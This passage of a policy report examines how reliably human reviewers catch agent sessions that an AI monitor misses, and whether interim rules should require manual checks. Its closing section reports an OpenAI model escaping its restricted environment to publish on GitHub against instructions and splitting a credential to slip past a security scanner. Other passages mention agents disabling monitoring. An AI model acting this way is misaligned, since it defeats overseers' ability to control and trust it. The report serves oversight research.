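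With 600 clean checks and a recognition rate of 70%, the limit is 3 ÷ (600 × 0.7), or 0.71%, instead of 0.5%. The table applies the same correction to other recognition rates.

| Share of bad sessions that reviewers recognise | Upper limit after 600 clean checks | Bad sessions this allows among 99,000 | Clean checks needed for a limit of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 495 | 600 |
| 88% | 0.57% | 563 | 682 |
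| 70% | 0.71% | 707 | 857 |
| 50% | 1% | 990 | 1,200 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 2,475 | 3,000 |

The 88% and 70% rows match the radiologists' results on the same cancers in the special session and in normal work, respectively. An organisation that tests its reviewers on a training set full of bad sessions could overestimate how many they catch in normal work, as a hospital would if it relied on the 88%. It should hide the test cases in reviewers' ordinary work and keep them fairly rare.

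The recognition rate is an estimate. If reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 80%. At the lower end, 600 clean checks would support a limit of only about 0.87%.

This correction also affects the example rule for reducing manual checks, which required 3,000 clean checks. With a 70% recognition rate, reaching the same conclusion would take about 4,300 checks. At 300 a week, that is more than 14 weeks instead of ten.

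### Why the monitor and the reviewer can fail together

A monitor and a human reviewer can make the same mistakes, just as two monitors can. Suppose a monitor and human reviewers all check every session, and the monitor misses 20% of bad sessions while the reviewers miss 30%. If their errors are unrelated, 6% of bad sessions get past both. If the reviewers miss 80% of the bad sessions that the monitor missed, 16% get past both. The table shows the results for 100 bad sessions in each case.

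| Outcome | Unrelated errors | Related errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch it | 56 | 66 |
| Only the monitor catches it | 24 | 14 |
| Only people catch it | 14 | 4 |
| Both miss it | 6 | 16 |

In both columns, the monitor misses 20 sessions and people miss 30, so testing them separately would not show whether 6% or 16% of bad sessions get past both.

Related errors also weaken the evidence from random samples. Reviewers may recognise 70% of all bad sessions but only 20% of those the monitor missed. The 20% rate applies when they check unflagged sessions, because the monitor missed every bad session there. At that rate, even after 600 clean checks, there could be up to 2,475 bad sessions among the 99,000 (last row of the correction table).

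Some targets are hard to spot. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. They missed a target both times almost twice as often as chance would predict (12.8% compared with 6.8%). Different people can also find the same targets difficult. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite work by Wolfe's group in which two people searched and one tended to miss the targets that the other had missed.

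People and monitors can also make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence. If an agent's log falsely records three items in a shopping cart, a monitor and a reviewer who both read only the log will probably miss the false entry. The reviewer could catch it by opening the cart.

Seeing the monitor's verdict can make reviewers more likely to miss what the monitor misses. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers in the study by Taib and colleagues missed 29% when they worked alone and 61% when they could see the AI's output. If a monitor missed 20% of bad sessions and reviewers missed the same shares of those, about 6% of all bad sessions would get past both when reviewers worked without the verdict, and about 12% when they saw it.

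An organisation can measure how well reviewers catch what a monitor misses by giving both the same planted sessions and recording which ones each misses. It would need many sessions. If the monitor missed 20 of 100 and reviewers missed 16 of those 20, the true share of the monitor's misses that reviewers also miss could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Adding disguised versions of sessions that the monitor missed in real use would make the estimate more precise.

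### Ways to improve manual checks

Researchers have tested few remedies on people who oversee AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from studies of medical imaging, baggage screening and laboratory search tasks.

| Remedy | Known tests with AI agents | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer records of the agent's work | Small user studies | Research on AI explanations |
| Automatic checks that make faults visible | Indirect, from the coding study | None used here |
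| Judging before seeing the monitor's verdict | None | Indirect, from breast screening |
| Planted cases for reviewers | None | Laboratory searches; airports use them |
| Second readers | None | Mixed results from visual searches |
| Limits on workload | None | Mostly proposals |
| More expertise | Not as a separate remedy | Studies of radiologists |
| Authority to stop an agent | None | Proposals |

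Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Judging such an interface by reviewers' speed or confidence would therefore be misleading.

Automatic checks look more promising, because participants in the coding study noticed defects much more readily when something visibly failed. A program could compare an agent's claim to have issued a refund with the payment database and show the reviewer any mismatch. Such checks catch only faults that someone has anticipated, so reviewers should still look for others.

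#### Hiding the monitor's verdict

Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the monitor's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of "pre-commitment", which also leaves a record for auditors to examine. The breast-screening results suggest that it would help reviewers catch cases the monitor missed. Showing them the monitor's verdict afterwards would keep some of the benefit of AI support, since they could then reconsider problems that only the monitor had flagged.

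It is difficult to hide the monitor's verdict from reviewers who know they are reading a sample of unflagged sessions. The invented organisation could mix its 600 random checks with the 1,000 flagged sessions that staff already read each month. About 3% of the combined queue would be bad, compared with perhaps 0.05% of the unflagged sessions alone, so mixing them might also reduce the effect of rarity. Urgent flags would still need an immediate response, but other reviewers could reread those sessions later without knowing the outcome. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on agent sessions.

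#### Planting known cases

Airports already test screeners during their normal work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. When screeners detect it, the system tells them it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

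Planted cases may also help people find real ones. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched for rare letters on a screen. They found 68.0% of the letters without planted targets and 75.6% with planted targets. Further tests suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, not just by giving participants feedback.

However, when all the planted cases were of one letter, participants became no better at finding the other. Similarly, if all the planted sessions contain data leaks, reviewers may become better at noticing leaks but no better at noticing sabotage. The planted sessions therefore need to vary, and some should resemble sessions the monitor is known to have missed.

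Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They compared double reading with having one person read each image, with many planted targets mixed in. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. This trade-off may be acceptable for agent sessions. If the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 3% in 600 checks, staff would have to reread 12 more sessions, which would take about two hours.

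The 32 students in the experiment by Becker and colleagues saw one planted case for every three ordinary ones. At that ratio, 600 ordinary checks would need 200 planted sessions, which would add 33 hours of reading. An organisation that only wanted to measure how well its reviewers perform could use fewer, but it should not expect the same improvement.

#### Second readers, time and workload

Adding a second reader doubles the work but may not cut misses by half. Becker and colleagues report conflicting results on whether double reading reduces the effect of rarity. Second readers are likely to help more if they cannot see the first reader's decision and if they use different evidence, such as the files an agent changed instead of its account of the changes.

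Making people spend longer on each case is not enough either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to improve searches for rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Reviewers of agent sessions still need enough time to open files and check claims, but a minimum reading time does not prove that they reviewed a session carefully.

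There is good reason to limit reviewers' workload, though the right limit is unknown. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in cybersecurity operations centres experience burnout, in a field where analysts face thousands of alerts a day. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, but do not test them on people who review agents.

An agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

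#### Expertise and authority

Experience offers some protection against automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists misjudged most cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The monitor's verdict therefore still needs to be hidden from expert checkers.

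Even experts may check too little if they have to meet a quota. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing quotas and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the agent's work.

Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in but advised that the evaluation could continue, so better detection would not have changed that decision. An organisation could let any reviewer pause an agent immediately and require someone more senior, outside the team that runs the agent, to approve a restart.

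## Should interim rules make manual checks compulsory?

The main reason to make manual checks compulsory is that otherwise people will read almost none of the sessions a monitor passes. The most serious objection is that reviewers miss so much that compulsory checks could make organisations feel safe without making them safer. Few people have debated this exact requirement. Most of the arguments come from wider debates about human oversight, and some apply better to approvals in advance than to random checks.

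### The case for a duty

An organisation that lets a monitor replace manual checks saves time and money, while other people may suffer if the monitor fails. The organisation also holds the records needed to measure the monitor's miss rate. It therefore seems fair to make the organisation show that its monitor works, and keep checking by hand until it has. US regulators already put this burden on water suppliers that want to replace hand samples with a turbidity meter.

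Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, proposes a similar burden of proof for governments. A public agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and obtain public approval before using it. But Green also thinks agencies should presume human oversight ineffective until they have evidence that it works. By that standard, an organisation would have to test its reviewers as well as its monitor.

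Where manual checks are not compulsory, human review can shrink to almost nothing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), estimates that roughly one in every one to two million of Anthropic's internal agent transcripts gets a dedicated human safety review. The company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and employees also see some of what their own agents do. Even so, the share is far smaller than the one session in 100 that the invented organisation reads.

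Manual checks also produce the data that an organisation needs to validate its monitor. In some settings, even a small sample would include bad sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that coding agents severely weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public dataset. At that rate, the invented organisation would have 1,900 such sessions a month. If its monitor missed half of them, a random sample of 600 unflagged sessions would include about six. The organisation's actual rate could be much higher or lower, and it would have to read some of its own sessions to find out.

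Competition is a reason to make manual checks compulsory rather than voluntary. Pistillo and colleagues argue that as AI agents take over more of a research process, the remaining human steps delay everything else, so the pressure to remove them grows. A company that chose to keep its checks could fall behind rivals that dropped theirs. A legal duty would apply equally to every company it covered, although competitors in other countries might escape it.

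### Cost and delay

Human review is already expensive. In a McKinsey example cited by The Business Times, it accounts for most of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent. Compulsory sampling would also be a heavier burden for small organisations, because how much a sample reveals depends mostly on the number of sessions people read, not their share of the total. Checking 600 sessions a month would cover 0.6% of the work at an organisation with 100,000 monthly sessions, but 30% at one with 2,000.

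A regulator could let small organisations build up their samples over a longer period, much as US water rules let smaller suppliers take fewer samples. An organisation with 2,000 sessions could read 100 a month, which would take about 17 hours, and reach 600 in half a year. It would notice faults later, so it might have to restrict its agents more tightly in the meantime.

A small sample can expose a monitor that misses nearly everything, but critics could also say that it proves too little to justify the time it takes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that nobody can practically rule out very low error rates without an extremely large sample, and the same is true of monitors that miss only a few sessions. Whether small samples are worth 100 hours a month depends on how much harm the agents could do.

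The objection about delay is strongest where an agent has to wait for approval. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that figure held for a whole project, removing every wait would make the project five times as fast. Much of the waiting is presumably for new instructions rather than safety checks, but the figure explains why companies resist adding more approvals. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that frequent or rushed approval requests can make reviews worse.

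Random checks after a session has finished don't hold up the agent, but they can delay other safety work if the same people also review flags. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 transcripts a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but they would probably postpone the random checks or rush them.

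*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limiting how much each reviewer may handle in a given period. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would have to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This limit would make compulsory checks more expensive during busy periods, but it would stop an organisation from meeting its quota by giving reviewers less time for each session.

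### Private and confidential sessions

Random checks let strangers read the work of people whose sessions have raised no suspicion. If staff read 600 of the 99,000 unflagged sessions each month, any one session has only a 0.6% chance of being read. But someone with 50 unflagged sessions a month has a 26% chance of having at least one read that month, and a 97% chance over a year.

Srikumar and Nguyen want privacy protections built into the format of agents' logs from the start, covering what the logs contain, who may see them and how long organisations keep them. For manual checks, software could remove names and account numbers before a reviewer opens a session. A business that uses another company's agent could do its own checks to keep its trade secrets in-house. But a reviewer who cannot see a customer's details may be unable to tell whether the agent sent them to the wrong person, and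 a business may not have anyone qualified to judge the agent's work.

Reviewers have privacy interests too. A good rule would require planted cases to test how many bad sessions reviewers recognise, and it might require records of how long they spend on each session. Mitchell and colleagues favour such measurements but acknowledge that they are a form of workplace surveillance, whose results an employer could reuse to judge staff performance. A rule could limit use of the data to testing and improving the checks, although reviewers might find it hard to tell whether their employer was complying.

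### False assurance

Green's main objection is that requiring human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, mostly laws, bills and official guidance. He concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, the policies reassure the public about flawed algorithms and shift the blame for harm from the leaders who chose an algorithm to the staff who operate it.

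One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a tool that can't change any decisions. If the tool could change them, the court needed to know whether it was good enough, and judges' discretion didn't show that it was.

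Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had chosen to use a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time. An AI company could similarly blame a reviewer who spent ten minutes on a session and missed the problem, even though its managers had set the time limit and the agent's permissions.

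*READY or Not* (2026) also warns that compulsory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checks. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews quotes the researcher Johannes Walter as saying that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

Green's argument applies most directly to a duty to approve agents' actions. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. A random check of finished sessions is meant to estimate how often the monitor fails, not to certify each action as safe. Green also wants agencies that adopt an algorithm to keep collecting evidence on how people work with it.

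Some of the objection still applies to random checks. A company could announce that its staff had examined 600 sessions and found nothing wrong, and most customers would not realise that the monitor might still have missed hundreds of bad sessions. A rule could require the company to publish the upper limit on missed sessions alongside the result. For the invented organisation, that limit would be 495, or 707 if reviewers recognise only 70% of the bad sessions they read.

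The company would need to measure that recognition rate. Under *READY or Not*, an organisation must either measure the success rate of human review or state it openly as an assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes several indicators, including how often reviewers catch planted faults and how often they overrule the machine. It argues that someone who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing its work. That test works better for approvals than for random checks. If the invented organisation's monitor had missed 50 sessions, a careful reviewer could read 600 unflagged ones and correctly find nothing, so only the planted faults would show whether the reviewer was paying attention.

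US law already makes such tests compulsory for clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review flags from AI monitors, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Most of Green's criticism would apply to a rule that required manual checks of sessions but not tests of the reviewers.

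Green also argues that an agency should improve an algorithm or stop using it if it needs frequent human correction. By the same reasoning, an organisation whose manual checks keep finding serious misses should have to restrict its agents or replace the monitor, because counting the misses alone would not protect anyone.

### A duty that punishes monitoring

A badly drafted rule could lead organisations to monitor less. Suppose one company runs a monitor and another, with identical agents, does not. If the duty applies only to companies that run a monitor, the first must spend 100 hours a month on manual checks and the second has to do none. The first could avoid this work by switching its monitor off, which would make its agents more dangerous.

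Basing the duty on what the agents can do would remove this incentive. Any organisation whose agents can move money, change live systems or delete data would have to check some sessions by hand, with or without a monitor. The required number of checks could be higher for organisations with no monitor and lower for those with a proven one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* offers a starting point because it reserves human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, or in which the system has low confidence.

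The rule would have to define an agent's powers carefully, because an agent may be able to do more than its permissions allow. One of OpenAI's models found a way out of its restricted environment and published its work on a public website. A definition based only on its official permissions would have left out some of what it could do.

Organisations might also look less hard for misses if every discovery could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. A regulator could reduce this problem by being more lenient about misses that an organisation finds through its own checks and reports than about those revealed by customer complaints. The organisation would still have to repair any harm.

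### Four designs and what they cost

The table shows what four possible rules would cost the invented organisation, at ten minutes a session and an assumed staff cost of $60 an hour. The 167 hours that staff already spend on flagged sessions would be on top of these figures, except under full review, which already includes them.

| Design | Manual checks a month | Staff time a month | Cost spread over all 100,000 sessions |
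|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 100,000 | About 16,700 hours | $10 each |
| Sampled review, large | 39,000 | 6,500 hours | $3.90 each |
| Sampled review, small | 600 | 100 hours | $0.06 each |
| Review only where there is reliance | As for sampled review if the organisation relies on its monitor; otherwise none | 100 to 6,500 hours, or none | $0.06 to $3.90 each, or nothing |
| Disclosure without a checking duty | None | Time to build and run tests | Depends on the tests |

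No one seems to support full review of every session. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) calls it impractical for large datasets and recommends sampling. It also suggests reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts in order to cover more of them. Reading them this way is good for learning an agent's habits but risky for safety checks, because the harmful step may be in the middle.

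Sampled review has more support. Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2*, a legal commentary, recommends randomised sampling, adversarial audits and clear procedures for stopping an agent, and dismisses memos that tell staff to review carefully as "theater". The small sample in the table costs six cents a session but can expose only a very poor monitor. The large sample needed to show a miss rate of at most 10% costs $3.90 a session, which would make many cheap uses of agents uneconomic.

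Pan would direct banks' reviewers towards the riskiest actions, and Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring of high-stakes uses. Focusing on risk in this way could make compulsory manual checks much cheaper, though people would still need to read a few low-risk sessions.

Requiring manual review only where companies rely on the monitor instead of human checks best fits the argument about the burden of proof. The invented organisation would have to review a sample of what the monitor passes, because its staff read none of it, while a company that had kept all its earlier checks would not have to do any more. The rule would be hard to enforce, because an inspector would need records of what staff did before the monitor was introduced, and a company that had never checked its agents could claim that the monitor had replaced nothing. A minimum duty to review, based on the agents' powers,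 would cover that company too.

GovAI and Apollo Research both favour disclosure, though neither presents it as an alternative to manual checks. GovAI wants companies to report how well their monitoring pipelines detect realistic test attacks. Pistillo and colleagues propose a US standard with two main measures of review: the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, and the time between an agent's action and the company's response. The first measure alone would not reveal the delay in OpenAI's September incident, when a person began reviewing the alert within minutes but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

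Disclosure would take much less staff time than a large sample. Reading 140 planted sessions would take about 23 hours if every one reached a reviewer, plus the time to write them. Disclosure would also let customers and governments compare companies. But planted flaws cannot reveal misconduct that nobody thought to plant, and a company with poor results would not have to do anything about them. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

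Outsiders would also have to trust the figures. Pistillo and colleagues want independent assessors to examine them, and say voluntary access is unlikely to be enough. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted in what they call the most extensive independent assessment so far. Apollo has tested monitors for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it knows the subject well, but it could also gain work from a rule requiring such tests.

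### Substitutes for manual checks

An organisation might prefer to limit the harm its agents can do by taking away permissions. This helps even when nobody knows the monitor's miss rate, because a bad session that gets through can do less damage. It can also make it practical to review every session of the kind where review matters most. If tighter permissions cut the number of sessions that can move money or change live systems from 500 a month to 50, reading them all would take about eight hours instead of 83.

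Srikumar and Nguyen support such limits but argue that they are not enough, because setting them requires predicting how an agent will fail. An organisation would still need a way to discover failures it had not predicted. Delaying irreversible actions would give it more time to find them, provided that someone checks the actions before they take effect.

A second monitor could read every session the first one passed, at far lower cost than human readers. If it flagged 1% of the 99,000 sessions, staff would still need about 165 hours to read those 990. It might also miss the same problems as the first, or fail to run at all. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A second monitor can reduce the number of misses, but people would still have to check a sample to find out by how much.

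Pausing the agents is the surest substitute for manual checks, because agents that are not running cannot do harm. A pause takes no reading time, but the organisation loses the work the agents would have done and has to decide what evidence would justify restarting them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule pauses activity only after a serious alert. In an earlier case, the company withdrew a whole model.

### OpenAI's long-running model

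OpenAI withdrew the model it had built for long tasks, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In its July 2026 account, OpenAI describes how the model misbehaved during limited, monitored use inside the company.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

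In another case, a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never received the whole credential. The model wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but someone who read the whole session would probably have noticed what the model was doing.

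OpenAI paused access to the model while it made the changes described earlier, including training the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and adding a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had observed no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

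The pause was a sensible response, and OpenAI gathered some evidence before ending it. But the replay tested the monitor mainly on misconduct that OpenAI already knew about, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour. The severity ratings also involved judgement. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, which may have contributed to the low rating.

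OpenAI's account does not mention people reading a random sample of the sessions that the new monitor passed. When the monitor pauses a session, the user, who wants the work finished, decides whether the model continues. Mitchell and colleagues recommend against giving oversight to someone who benefits from approving the result. An interim rule could have required OpenAI, before it widened access again, to have people read a random sample of passed sessions and to have someone independent decide whether paused sessions continue.

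Opponents of compulsory checks could reply that OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and published its mistakes without a law requiring it to read any particular number of sessions. Supporters could answer that OpenAI also decided when to restart the model and what evidence was enough, and that it published this account only after access had resumed.
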